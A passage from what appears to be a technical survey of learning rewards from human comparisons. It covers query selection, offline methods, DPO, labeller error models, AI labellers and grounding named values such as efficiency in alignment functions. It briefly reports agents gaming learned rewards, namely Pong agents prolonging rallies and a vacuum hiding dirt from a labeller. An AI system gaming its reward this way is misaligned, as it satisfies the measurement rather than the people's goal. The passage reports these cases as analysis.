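Hu and colleagues suggest that this happens because the pairs that would most improve the reward model often show behaviour that the agent no longer engages in. Suppose an agent is learning to drive through the city and the networks disagree about two stretches of highway. Comparing the two stretches will make the reward model more accurate overall, but it won't help the agent choose its next turn. In their small navigation task, with a budget of eight simulated comparisons, most of the segments chosen at random or by disagreement lay away from the places the agent was then visiting.

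They back this up with a bound. Let ε be the average error of the reward model on the steps that the current policy takes, and let α be the average error from estimating the value function itself. The total error in the value function, averaged over the same steps, is then at most

ε / (1 − γ) + α.

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 per step adds at most 1 to the error in a policy's estimated value. Reward errors in states the policy never visits don't affect this bound. The bound only limits the error in evaluating the current policy, and doesn't guarantee that the agent will find a better one.

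They remedy this by picking pairs at random from recent behaviour, typically the last ten trajectories. This change alone clearly improved Lee and colleagues' method on three tasks. When Hu and colleagues instead drew 20 or 50 percent of the pairs from the whole buffer, performance fell.

I would be wrong to carry this advice over to every goal, as their own illustration suggests.

In the example, a robot is learning to pick up blocks, and the labeller's answer teaches it not to harm people. Hu and colleagues consider the question wasted because it doesn't help with grasping. But it could be the most important question for someone trying to teach safety, and the last ten trajectories may contain nothing dangerous to ask about.

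*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) searches the whole buffer for pairs instead. Its agent also learns to predict how its surroundings will respond, and it plans by predicting trajectories and favouring those with a high or uncertain return. To choose pairs, the program adds the ensemble's average probability that the first segment is better to the spread of its predictions. This rule can favour a pair on which the networks already agree. For example, three predictions of 0.95 score higher than predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. In tests with simulated answers, the rule still did better on difficult robot-arm tasks than choosing pairs by disagreement or by closeness to 0.5. Nabail and colleagues did not compare it with choosing recent behaviour, so it's unclear which approach is better.

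Another approach is to aim the comparisons at features of the task that a person's earlier input left unclear. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) do this in *Asking Smarter Questions*, and also tell the person which features to look at. In simulation, targeting the questions did up to 30.8 percent better than a standard method when there were few questions. For a contested value, telling people what to look at could also influence their answers.

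### Learning from a fixed dataset

The loop above is online, meaning that the agent keeps producing new behaviour and labellers keep judging it. In offline learning, the agent gets a fixed collection of trajectories, with comparisons for some of them, and never acts during training. This suits tasks where trial and error is dangerous or labellers are available only once. The usual procedure is to fit a reward model to the comparisons, use it to score all the stored trajectories, and then train a policy on them.

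The drawback is that nobody can correct the reward model when the policy moves away from the data. Christiano and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when they collected all their simulated answers at the start but let the agent keep acting. In Pong, the reward model captured only part of the goal, so some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

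*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* trains the policy against an adversary that selects unfavourable estimates of its return, which keeps the policy pessimistic about behaviour the data cover poorly. Offline agents can still fail where the data are sparse. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used 2,000 simulated comparisons to train agents offline to move a point to one of four corners. The average return was 927 for the top left corner and 6 for the bottom right. They attribute the failure mainly to how rarely the trajectories visited the bottom right corner.

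### Skipping the reward model

Fitting a separate reward model complicates a system, as *Aligning Diffusion Behaviors with Q-functions for Efficient Continuous Control* (2024) points out, and a model fitted to few comparisons may generalise badly. Several methods therefore fit the policy directly to the comparisons.

The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which developers use for language models. *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (2024) describes it as combining reward learning and policy training in one step. It starts from the common practice of maximising reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from an initial policy. Under the best policy for that objective, the reward of an answer equals

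β ln(new probability / initial probability) + a constant that depends only on the prompt.

When labellers compare two answers to the same prompt, the constant cancels, so the rest of the reward can replace the returns in the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose β is 1, and training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B. The difference in reward is ln 2 − ln 0.5 = 1.39, so the model predicts that labellers prefer A 80 percent of the time. Training adjusts the policy until these predictions fit the labellers' choices.

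This is harder to apply to robots, because the two segments usually start in different states, so the constants no longer cancel. Contrastive Preference Learning, a 2024 method, avoids the problem by assuming that labellers judge segments by how far each action fell short of the best one available, rather than by their total reward.

Yang and colleagues first use the unlabelled trajectories to learn which states tend to follow each action, and summarise this in vectors of up to a few hundred numbers. They represent a task as a direction in the space of these vectors, and use the comparisons to find a direction that points towards the preferred segments and away from the rejected ones. A policy that takes this direction as an input then performs the task. Under the paper's assumptions, finding the direction is equivalent to fitting a Bradley–Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of the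 vector's entries, so the method still learns a reward model, with only a small set of weights.

With 2,000 simulated comparisons, this method reached an average return of 847 on four tasks with a four-legged robot, against 631 for the best existing offline method. In a related test on the same robot, cutting the comparisons to 200 lowered performance by only about 10 percent. The advantage was much less consistent on datasets with human labels. Yang and colleagues' method scored 89 against a rival method's 75 on one version of a task where a robot hand manipulates a pen, but 70 against 76 on another version, and 71 against 70 on a button-pressing task. These tasks also differ from the simulated ones in other ways, so the human labels may not be the reason.

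The method in *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization* (Kang and Oh, 2026) still fits a reward model first, but it trains the value function to agree with that model only on differences in total return between trajectories. The standard approach requires agreement at every step, even though comparisons of whole trajectories determine only those differences.

It works because a value function implies a reward for each step. If the predicted return is 3 before a step and 1 after it, the implied reward is 2. The sum of these rewards over a trajectory is its implied return. Suppose the reward model gives trajectories A and B returns of 2 and 1. A value function with implied returns of 5 and 4 has no loss, because the difference is also 1. With implied returns of 4 and 2, the difference is 2 and the loss is (2 − 1)² = 1. The policy then takes the action with the highest predicted return.

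Kang and Oh prove that, if the data has good enough coverage, the number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted shortfall from the best policy, so halving the shortfall takes four times as many. In tests on eight robot-arm tasks with 500 and 1,000 comparisons, the method consistently outperformed existing ones, and using the new loss in three existing algorithms improved them too. Kang and Oh do not say, when presenting these tests, whether people or a program supplied the answers.

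A designer who wants a working definition of fairness can inspect the score that a separate reward model gives each step. With DPO, the designer can calculate only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, using the policy's probabilities.

### How many comparisons?

The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on the task. The table gives average returns from Hu and colleagues' experiments, which all used simulated answers. The last column is for an agent trained on the true reward.

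| Task | Comparisons | Lee and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, walking | 60 | 205 | 672 | 949 |
| Two-legged robot, walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Two-legged robot, walking | 150 | 571 | 862 | 949 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 600 | 167 | 404 | 660 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 1,000 | 410 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing up | 5,000 | 28 | 79 | 503 |
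| Humanoid, standing up | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |

Hu and colleagues' full method also trains more often on recent steps and cuts each labelled segment into many shorter ones, so its lead doesn't come only from better questions. On the humanoid, the method appears to fail after 5,000 comparisons but performs almost as well as training on the true reward after 10,000, so a small trial can mislead.

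Nabail and colleagues' budgets vary just as widely, with 500 simulated comparisons for closing a door and 10,000 for hammering a nail. Success rates, averaged over all of training, were 98 percent for the door and 30 percent for the nail.

Better credit assignment can reduce the number of comparisons needed. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, train a second network to predict what happens next, and measure its attention weight on each earlier step. They then push the reward model towards dividing a segment's return in the same proportions. If the return is 4 and one step gets 60 percent of the attention, the target for that step is 2.4. On robot-arm tasks with hand-coded target rewards, this method reached a success rate of at least 80 percent with as little as half the feedback that other methods needed. It assumes that the steps that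 best predict the future are also the ones labellers cared about. That seems plausible for opening a drawer, but less so for fairness, because an unfair act may have little effect on what happens next.

The human effort required also depends on how long each comparison takes. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per pair. The researchers estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. They found that longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame, and chose the shortest clips that didn't leave people spending most of their time working out what was happening. People would need much longer to judge a month of nursing shifts than a second of walking.

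*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) therefore compares types of feedback by total time, which is the number of questions multiplied by the average time per question. Comparisons took longer per question than the alternative, sparse labels, but produced considerably better performance after 20 minutes of feedback. Even after 40 minutes, they brought no obvious improvement in the deployed agent's safety.

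## Do people compare behaviour as the model assumes?

People may judge by something other than returns, decline to choose, contradict themselves, make mistakes or miss part of what happened. Each breaks a different assumption of the Bradley–Terry model, and some distort the learned reward much more than others.

### Outcomes or decisions

Suppose a delivery van is five moves from its destination. Each move earns a reward of −1, and arriving earns 50. In segment A, the van drives two moves towards the destination, for a return of −2. In segment B, it drives two moves away but picks up a coin worth 1 on the second, for a return of −1. If labellers compare returns, as the model assumes, they should prefer A only 26.9 percent of the time. Most people would probably prefer A, because it leaves the van three moves from its destination instead of seven.

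Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how far the actions in a segment fall short of the best ones available. They call this shortfall regret. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is

best achievable return at the start − (return of the segment + best achievable return at the end).

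The regret for A is 45 − (−2 + 47) = 0, and for B it is 45 − (−1 + 43) = 3. Lower regret is better, so applying the logistic formula to the difference of 3 gives a 95.3 percent chance that the labeller prefers A.

When chance affects the outcome, regret depends on the expected return of each action, not the outcome itself, so buying a lottery ticket has the same regret whether or not it wins. A labeller who compares returns, however, prefers the winning ticket. Judgements about safety are ambiguous in the same way. If a driver runs a red light and hits nobody, one labeller may call the trip safe because nothing happened, while another may call it unsafe because the driver chose to run the light.

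To test the idea, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, let them play it, and then asked them to compare pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people. The average loss was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for the model based on returns and 0.57 for the one based on regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50, 54 and 57 percent for the answers people actually gave. The regret model fits better than the returns model, but it still leaves a lot of people's answers unexplained.

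The better fit mattered most when data were scarce. The regret model succeeded more often with about 18 to 90 answers, but with about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. The return model had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers had collected a second batch of answers solely to help it. Without that batch, the return model did worse than driving at random.

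Regret-based answers can also carry more information than return-based ones. Suppose an agent can play safe and get 0, or take a gamble with an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10, which is worth 0.5 on average. A labeller who compares returns without error prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing. They would give the same answers if the prize were 9, even though the gamble would then be worse than playing safe on average. A labeller who goes by regret prefers the gamble when the prize is 11, even if it loses, and prefers playing safe when the prize is 9. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based answers, covering every pair of segments, always determine which policies are best.

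This requires labellers who can recognise the best behaviour. The workers in the study knew the rewards and had played the game, whereas someone judging a month of nursing shifts may not know what the best possible schedule was.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by returns. Regret is also a sum over steps, so the reward model can fit the answers perfectly, but it learns minus the regret of each step. When actions have predictable results, this equals the true reward plus potential shaping, so the best policy stays the same. However, every step on the van's best route scores 0, including the last one, which reaches the destination. Someone who reads the scores can therefore see which decisions were mistakes, but not the van's goal.

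### Training the labeller to fit the model

Designers could also try to change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways to do this with the delivery game. In the first, groups of about 40 people saw either the return or the regret of each segment. Their answers became significantly more consistent with whichever number they saw, although nobody told them to use it. Designers couldn't show these numbers outside an experiment, because the true reward is unknown.

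In the second, the researchers taught people to calculate returns or regret, with ten people in each group. This also changed their answers as intended. The researchers then trained new groups in the same way and tested them on a different game, about a spaceship. Only the training on returns carried over. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out, and those trained on regret did report more trouble concentrating. Training on regret also had less room to improve answers, because untrained people already answered much as the regret model predicts.

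Answers that fit the model better didn't always produce a better reward function. In the original game, learning from people trained to compare by returns worked less well than learning from untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to return-based answers leaving much about the reward undetermined.

The third method was to change only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people slightly but significantly towards judging by returns. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on how well regret predicted their answers, but with nine people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people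 to consider what had happened and where the van ended up, but the question moved people significantly towards judging the decisions instead.

Small changes in wording can alter what a comparison measures, sometimes in ways the designer didn't intend. A labeller asked "Which schedule is fairer?" could judge either the resulting workloads or the scheduler's choices given the information it had. People may also answer strategically. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to have.

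### When the labeller declines to choose

Both of these studies let people answer "can't tell" and discarded those answers. That makes sense if the labeller was confused, but a labeller may understand both trajectories and still decline to rank them because, for example, one is faster and the other is safer.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, treat this refusal as information. Their labeller, whom they call the expert, can say that A is better, that B is better, that they are equally good or that they are incomparable. Let x be A's advantage over B in speed and y its advantage in safety, with negative numbers when B is ahead. Each answer then has a score:

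- A is better: (x + y) / 2
- B is better: −(x + y) / 2
- equally good: α
- incomparable: γ|x − y| / √2 + β

The probability of an answer is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all four answers. α and β describe how readily the expert calls a tie or declines, and γ (which is not the discount factor here) describes how sensitive the expert is to conflict between the objectives. With more than two objectives, the spread of the differences replaces |x − y|.

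Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0 and γ is 0.707. If A is ahead by 3 on both speed and safety, the expert prefers A 88 percent of the time. If A is ahead by 3 on speed and behind by 3 on safety, the expert calls the pair incomparable 85 percent of the time. If the two are equal on both, a tie is the most likely answer, at 35 percent.

An agent can still learn the total of the objectives from such an expert, given enough varied comparisons, and find the policy that maximises it. This is because the odds of preferring A to B in this model depend only on x + y. With two objectives, the agent can also learn each one separately, except for which is which and how large the conflicts between them are. It can then offer several, though perhaps not all, of the policies that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on the other.

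With three objectives, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the same answers. Policies that weight the objectives fairly equally are still Pareto optimal, but others may only come close. Drago and colleagues consider the guarantees of little use with more than three objectives.

The designer also has to know the number of objectives in advance. Finding the smallest number that fits a set of answers is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. Drago, Mussi and Metelli showed this in an earlier paper, *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, which represents preferences as an ordering that leaves some trajectories unranked.

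Allowing refusals also makes fitting harder. Any model that treats them sensibly has a loss with several local minima, so training can stop at one that isn't the global minimum. The error bound for such a solution includes a term that grows with the share of pairs the expert declined to rank and doesn't shrink with more data. Drago and colleagues give a procedure that avoids this problem when there are two objectives.

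A more basic difficulty is that choosing the policy with the highest total means trading speed against safety one for one, on the model's scale, even though the expert mostly refused to make that trade. The exchange rate comes from assuming that the expert's few clear choices depend on x + y. The paper supports its method with proofs and a small grid-world example, so it is still an open question whether people's refusals follow this formula.

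### Preferences that go round in circles

A labeller can also have a clear preference about every pair without following any reward function. Suppose someone compares three ways for a robot to carry a tray and prefers whichever is better on at least two of position, speed and stability:

| | Position | Speed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | middle | worst | best |
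| C | worst | best | middle |

Suppose a labeller always prefers whichever of two behaviours is better on at least two of position, speed and stability. A beats B on position and speed, B beats C on position and stability, and C beats A on speed and stability. If the labeller compares each pair equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same return. It then predicts a 50 percent chance for every answer, although the labeller always gives the same answer for a given pair. If the labeller never compares A with C, the model will rank A first with high confidence.

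*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) traces this two-out-of-three rule to a 1954 paper. Majority votes can produce the same kind of cycle, even if every voter is consistent.

Without a reward to maximise, an agent can look for a policy that no other policy beats on average. In the example, it would carry the tray in each of the three ways a third of the time. Against any single way, this mixture wins a third of the comparisons, loses a third and ties the rest. If the preferences come from a reward function, the policies that meet this criterion are the ones that maximise it.

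Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that such a policy always exists in their setting and that it needs to depend only on the current state, not the whole history. It can be calculated in time polynomial in the number of states and actions, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. They also give a faster approximate method, which they tried with neural networks on 13 tasks.

Their setting compares single steps and averages the results over an endless run, so it doesn't directly cover a judgement about a whole month of shifts. A policy that is unbeaten on average may also not satisfy the people it affects. Nurses might object to a rota that picks one of three principles at random each week, even if no single principle would win more comparisons.

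### Mistaken, hurried and short-sighted labellers

The Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will be inconsistent when they compare trajectories with similar returns, and Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* that they are. But the model also predicts that mistakes on easy pairs will be very rare, and people who are rushed or lack expertise still make them. In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) put realistic error rates between 5 and 38 percent and cite a 25 percent rate of disagreement among labellers.

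Researchers often study these faults by building them into simulated labellers. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, includes one labeller that gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability and another that skips a pair if neither segment earns much reward. The skipping labeller poorly represents someone torn between speed and safety, because it skips when both options are bad rather than when the two goals conflict. A third, short-sighted labeller gives more weight to the end of a segment. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the next one, the last seven steps of a 50-step segment carry just over half the weight. *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from unreliable answers, uses the same faulty labellers, along with one that rates two segments as equal when their rewards are close.

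Random mistakes by labellers make returns look closer together than they are. Suppose a labeller would prefer A to B 95.3 percent of the time, which corresponds to a difference in return of 3, but reports the opposite preference on a random 20 percent of pairs. The labeller then chooses A 77.2 percent of the time, and the fitted difference is 1.22. The same error rate shrinks a true difference of 1 to 0.57. The larger difference was three times the smaller one and is now only about twice as large, so the mistakes change the relative sizes of the differences as well as their overall scale.

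Rajaram and colleagues cite earlier work which found that an error rate of 10 percent is enough to reduce an agent's performance significantly. Their method drops the Bradley–Terry model. It learns what the preferred trajectories have in common and rewards behaviour for resembling them, so one wrong answer has less influence. On simulated control tasks with 20 percent of the answers wrong, its agents scored 31 percent higher on average than those trained by existing methods. Scores for the existing methods changed by up to 73 percent between clean and noisy data, but this is the largest change observed and not a measure of how much 20 percent errors usually reduce performance.

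Some methods try to filter out suspicious answers, but an unusual answer isn't always a mistake. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PrefMoE* that labellers may use different criteria, and that the same person may answer the same question differently on another occasion. Their reward model combines four sub-models, with weights that depend on the whole trajectory. Trained on human answers, it had the highest average score in each of three groups of tasks, but no method was best on every task. Filtering is risky for a contested value because it could remove the answers of everyone who understands the value differently from the majority.

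Hirota and colleagues avoid close comparisons by showing people one trajectory at a time and letting them say what to change, such as "move farther from the stove". In their studies with a real robot, people rated the results 23.9 percent higher on average than those from comparisons, and the method used their time 11.3 percent more efficiently. A remark like this also identifies which feature of the behaviour the person cared about, which the algorithm would have to infer from a comparison.

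### What the judge cannot see

If two trajectories look the same to the labeller, repeated comparisons can't show which is better, however many there are. A labeller who sees only the floor will prefer a robot vacuum that covers up dirt to one that leaves a little showing, so the agent learns to make the floor look clean.

Judging decisions requires more information than judging outcomes. Someone who watches an ambulance wait at a junction can't tell whether waiting was a mistake unless they know whether the other road was open. The workers in the study by Knox and colleagues could see the whole map, so the study tested whether people judge by regret under favourable conditions.

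The AI judge in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* saw much less. The researchers gave the model, GPT-5.6 Luna, single still images drawn at random from all the robot arm's attempts, and it ranked them by how far the task seemed to have progressed. In the best set-up, the trained agents finished with an average success rate of 86 percent. A still image was evidently enough for tasks such as opening a drawer, where the result is visible, but it wouldn't show whether the arm had hit somebody earlier in the attempt.

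### AI models as labellers

AI labellers don't get tired, and they can repeatedly rank several images in one request. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* gives these practical advantages over people as reasons for using them. Its experiments show that a model's judgements can be good enough to train a robot on simple physical tasks, but they included no human labellers, so they don't show whether people or models are more accurate.

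For values, the important question is what standard the model applies. Yuan and colleagues warn that a model's judgements may follow criteria that differ from what people intend, and may change with the wording of the prompt. Such errors are harder to correct than a tired person's occasional slips, which are random and partly cancel out across many people. If one model treats "fair" as "equal" when the designer meant "reciprocal", it may do so in every answer, and its consistency will make the data look reliable.

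### When the right order is enough

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* argues that a reward model doesn't have to describe people's judgements accurately, as long as it puts the options in the right order. Any increasing transformation of the true reward will therefore do. The paper shows that the Bradley–Terry model meets this requirement, and that a simple classifier trained to predict which option wins can meet it too. Rajaram and colleagues report that in tests on language models, the classifier did better than Bradley–Terry when more than 10 percent of the answers were wrong.

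This reply is strongest when people's mistakes are random. If they are equally likely to make a mistake on every pair, and do so less than half the time, most comparisons of any pair will still favour the better option. With enough comparisons, a program can recover the order of the options, though not how much better one is than another. The order is enough to pick the best of ten finished responses from a language model.

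An agent that acts over many steps usually needs more than rewards in the right order, because it adds up rewards. Suppose one trajectory earns 3 and then 0, and another earns 2 and then 2. Squaring every reward keeps the single steps in the right order, but it turns totals of 3 and 4 into 9 and 8, so the agent picks the wrong trajectory. Chance causes a similar problem. In the earlier gamble, shrinking the prize from 11 to 9 keeps the outcomes in the same order but makes the agent turn down a good bet.

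The reply also fails when labellers' mistakes are systematic. Suppose behaviour A earns 5 and then 0, behaviour B earns 0 and then 4, and a labeller gives the first step half weight. A is better, with a total of 5 against 4, but the labeller values A at 2.5 and B at 4. Someone who judges a month of nursing shifts mostly by the last week makes the same kind of mistake. Collecting more answers from such labellers only strengthens the reward model's incorrect ranking.

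## How can comparisons give a named value a meaning an agent can act on?

When labellers say which of two behaviours is better, the reward model combines everything they care about into one number. A designer who wants to make an agent drive safely, or to measure how safe a trip was, needs a separate function for safety. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues set out a framework for learning one such function for each value from comparisons.

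### From a word to a function

In this framework, an alignment function gives a value's label, such as "efficiency", a meaning in one task. It assigns every trajectory a number, which is higher the more the trajectory promotes the value. For the driver choosing between the centre and the highway, the alignment function for efficiency could be minus the travel time, and the one for sustainability minus the fuel burnt.

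A task's grounding is the set of alignment functions for all its values. Here it scores each route on efficiency and then sustainability, giving (−1.8, −2.0) for the centre and (−2.1, −1.2) for the highway. A grounding is specific to its task, so "efficiency" would need a different function in a hospital.

An agent chooses one action at a time, so the framework assumes that a trajectory's score for a value is the sum of rewards for its steps. Each value has its own reward function, so at every step the agent receives a list of rewards, called a reward vector, instead of a single number. To train a policy, the designer multiplies each reward by a weight and adds the results. This produces an ordinary reward function that any of the usual algorithms can train on.

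Before the learning starts, somebody has to choose the list of values, and the people concerned have to understand each one in roughly the same way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues think this is realistic in some fields, and give the medical principles of autonomy and beneficence as examples. Experts then have to compare trajectories on one value at a time.

### The question supplies the meaning

The algorithm never uses the value's name. To learn efficiency and sustainability, the program runs the same procedure on two sets of comparisons, one for each value. If someone swapped the two files, the function named "efficiency" would measure fuel, and the training loss would be just as low. The only link between a function and the value it is named after is the question the labellers answered, such as "Which route is more sustainable?", and what they took it to mean.

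The function learned from comparisons can be misleading even when labellers understand the question. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that chance correlations in the data could tie a value to the wrong attribute. For example, if the route that burns less fuel is also the quieter one in every pair, the comparisons can't show which attribute the value depends on.

The recorded features also limit what a value can come to mean. Osman, Rodriguez-Soto and Sabater-Mir (2025), in *Instilling Organisational Values in Firefighters through Simulation-Based Training*, point out that people often associate professionalism with following standard procedures, but it may also include staying composed and communicating well. If the program records how intense the fire is but not what the firefighter says over the radio, it can't learn from any number of comparisons that professionalism includes communication.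 Labellers who watched a video might still take the radio calls into account, but the reward model would treat that part of their judgement as noise.

### Why the right order is not enough

Suppose the driver considers efficiency twice as important as sustainability and uses weights of 2 and 1. The combined scores are

centre: 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6

highway: 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4.

The highway wins, even though it is slower and the driver cares more about time, because it saves a lot of fuel for a small delay. Now measure fuel in a unit twice as large, which halves every sustainability score:

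centre: 2 × (−1.8) + (−1.0) = −4.6

highway: 2 × (−2.1) + (−0.6) = −4.8.

The centre route wins, with the same roads and weights as before. It is still the more efficient route, and the highway is still the more sustainable one.

So "twice as important" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the units. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues caution that the combined scores depend on those units. In the original units, the driver should switch to the centre once efficiency has more than 2.67 times the weight of sustainability. After the change of units, the threshold is 1.33 times.

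This complicates learning from comparisons, because choices between two options fix the scale of a reward only relative to the labeller's errors. If people judge travel times more consistently than sustainability, a Bradley–Terry fit will stretch the efficiency scores relative to the sustainability scores. An agent that combines the two reward functions could then choose the wrong route, even if each function ranks every pair of routes correctly.

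Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard. They call a learned grounding equivalent to the true one if the two rank every pair of trajectories the same way under every choice of weights. The learned scores can differ from the true ones as long as they preserve the trade-offs between values.

### Labels that show how much

To meet this standard, the researchers ask for a graded label y on each comparison between trajectories A and B, rather than just a choice. The label is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much more A promotes the value than B does. It equals the output of the Bradley–Terry formula for the true alignment scores of A and B, but it isn't a probability. A label of 0.574 means that A's alignment score is 0.3 higher than B's, whereas in the usual model it would mean that a labeller would prefer A 57.4 percent of the time.

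If A is the centre route and B is the highway route, the graded label is 0.574 for efficiency and 0.310 for sustainability, whereas plain labels would be 1 and 0. Halving the sustainability scores would leave the plain labels unchanged but move the graded label from 0.310 to 0.401, so graded labels contain the information needed to determine which route is preferred.

The loss is the same cross-entropy as for plain answers, with the graded label as y, and it is lowest when the model's prediction p equals y. Suppose the model scores the centre 1 higher on efficiency, so that p is 0.731. The gradient is 0.731 − 0.574 = 0.157, and training shrinks the difference in reward until it reaches 0.3. The rewards therefore stay finite even if the labeller never contradicts themselves.

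Such labels are hard to get from people, since nobody can look at two routes and report 0.574. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking people to rate both trajectories on a scale and putting the ratings into the formula in place of the scores. Ratings of 4 and 3 would give a label of 0.731, and ratings of 5 and 1 would give 0.982. The ratings only have to be right relative to each other within a pair, which should help if a person's scale drifts over time.

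With this method, one point on the rating scale becomes one unit of reward. Someone who uses the whole scale for efficiency but stays near the middle for sustainability makes efficiency count for more, perhaps without intending to. A five-point scale allows only nine labels, and the method brings back numerical scores, which were slower and less accurate than comparisons in the experiments by Shah and colleagues.

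The researchers also mention combining plain answers from many people. If 57 out of 100 people called the centre more efficient, the label could be 0.57. But this label measures how divided people are, which can differ greatly from how far apart the routes are. If one route is a minute faster and everyone can see a clock, all 100 people will agree. The label is then 1, and the fitted difference grows without limit even though the real difference is tiny.

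### What exact labels guarantee

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove three propositions about labels that follow the formula exactly.

Proposition 1 assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward, that training reaches the lowest possible loss, and that a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories in the data. Each trajectory's learned return then equals its true return plus the same constant.

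The proof starts at the lowest loss, where every prediction equals its label, so every learned difference in return equals the true difference. If the learned return of A is 5 too high and the data compare A with B, the learned return of B must also be 5 too high. The same holds for any trajectory compared with B, and so on along the chain of comparisons. Plain answers can leave the estimates infinite even when such a chain exists, but with graded labels, the chain is enough.

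Proposition 1 says nothing about trajectories outside the data. A neural network could match every label and still misjudge a new route.

Proposition 2 is about combining values. Suppose that for each value, the learned return equals the true return multiplied by a positive number b, plus a constant. If b is the same for all the values, the learned grounding is equivalent to the true one. The constants can differ from value to value, because each of them adds the same amount to every trajectory's total. Different multipliers can change the choice, as they did in the route example, where b was 1 for efficiency and 0.5 for sustainability. Under the conditions of Proposition 1, b is 1 for every value, so the two results together guarantee the right ranking of the trajectories in the data, whatever the weights.

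The guarantee takes the units of the true alignment functions as given. In a simulation, these units come from a formula. When people do the labelling, the units come from how they use the rating scale, so the labellers have to decide how much safety is equivalent to a given amount of comfort. The mathematics can preserve this trade-off, but it provides no way to check whether the labellers chose the right one.

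Proposition 3 extends the result to behaviour outside the data, under the stronger assumption that the true and learned rewards are both weighted sums of the same p features. Comparing p + 1 well-chosen trajectories with one another then determines the reward of every possible step exactly, with no leftover constant.

Take two features, minutes and litres of fuel, and three routes:

| Route | Minutes | Litres |
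|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 |
| B | 14 | 2 |
| C | 12 | 5 |

Suppose the labels put A ahead of B by 2 and ahead of C by 3. Only one pair of weights, −1 per minute and −1 per litre, fits both differences. The program can then use these weights to score any other route.

"Well-chosen" means that the table of feature totals, with one row per trajectory and an added column of ones, has rank p + 1, so no column is a weighted sum of the others. The column of ones is there because comparisons can't detect a constant added to every return. If route C had burnt 3 litres instead of 5, the condition would fail, because the minutes plus twice the litres would equal 18 on every route. Adding 1 to the weight on minutes and 2 to the weight on litres would then raise all three returns by 18, and no comparison between the routes would reveal the change.

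### When no choice of trajectories is good enough

In some tasks, no choice of trajectories can meet the rank condition. This can happen when a program represents categories with one-hot features, which means one feature per category, set to 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the rest. Suppose a fire has five levels of intensity and every trajectory lasts 50 steps. One trajectory might spend 10 steps with no fire, 20 with a low fire, 15 with a moderate one, 5 with a high one and none with a severe one. The five totals add up to 50 for every trajectory, so the five columns add up to 50 times the column of ones, and the table never has full rank.

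Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used one-hot features and 50-step trajectories in one of their two test tasks, so Proposition 3 doesn't apply there. Adding 0.1 to the reward at every level of fire raises every return by 5 and changes none of the labels. This addition matters only if the agent can end a run early.

The learned rewards still came out at about the right level, which the researchers attribute to the last layer of their network. It restricts every reward to between −1 and 1, the same range as the true rewards. Since the true rewards reach both ends of that range, shifting all of them up or down would push some outside it. The researchers knew the range because they had the formula for the true rewards, but nobody would know it in a task where labellers are the only source of information about a value.

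### Firefighters and Roadworld

Both test tasks are simulations in which a formula defines each value.

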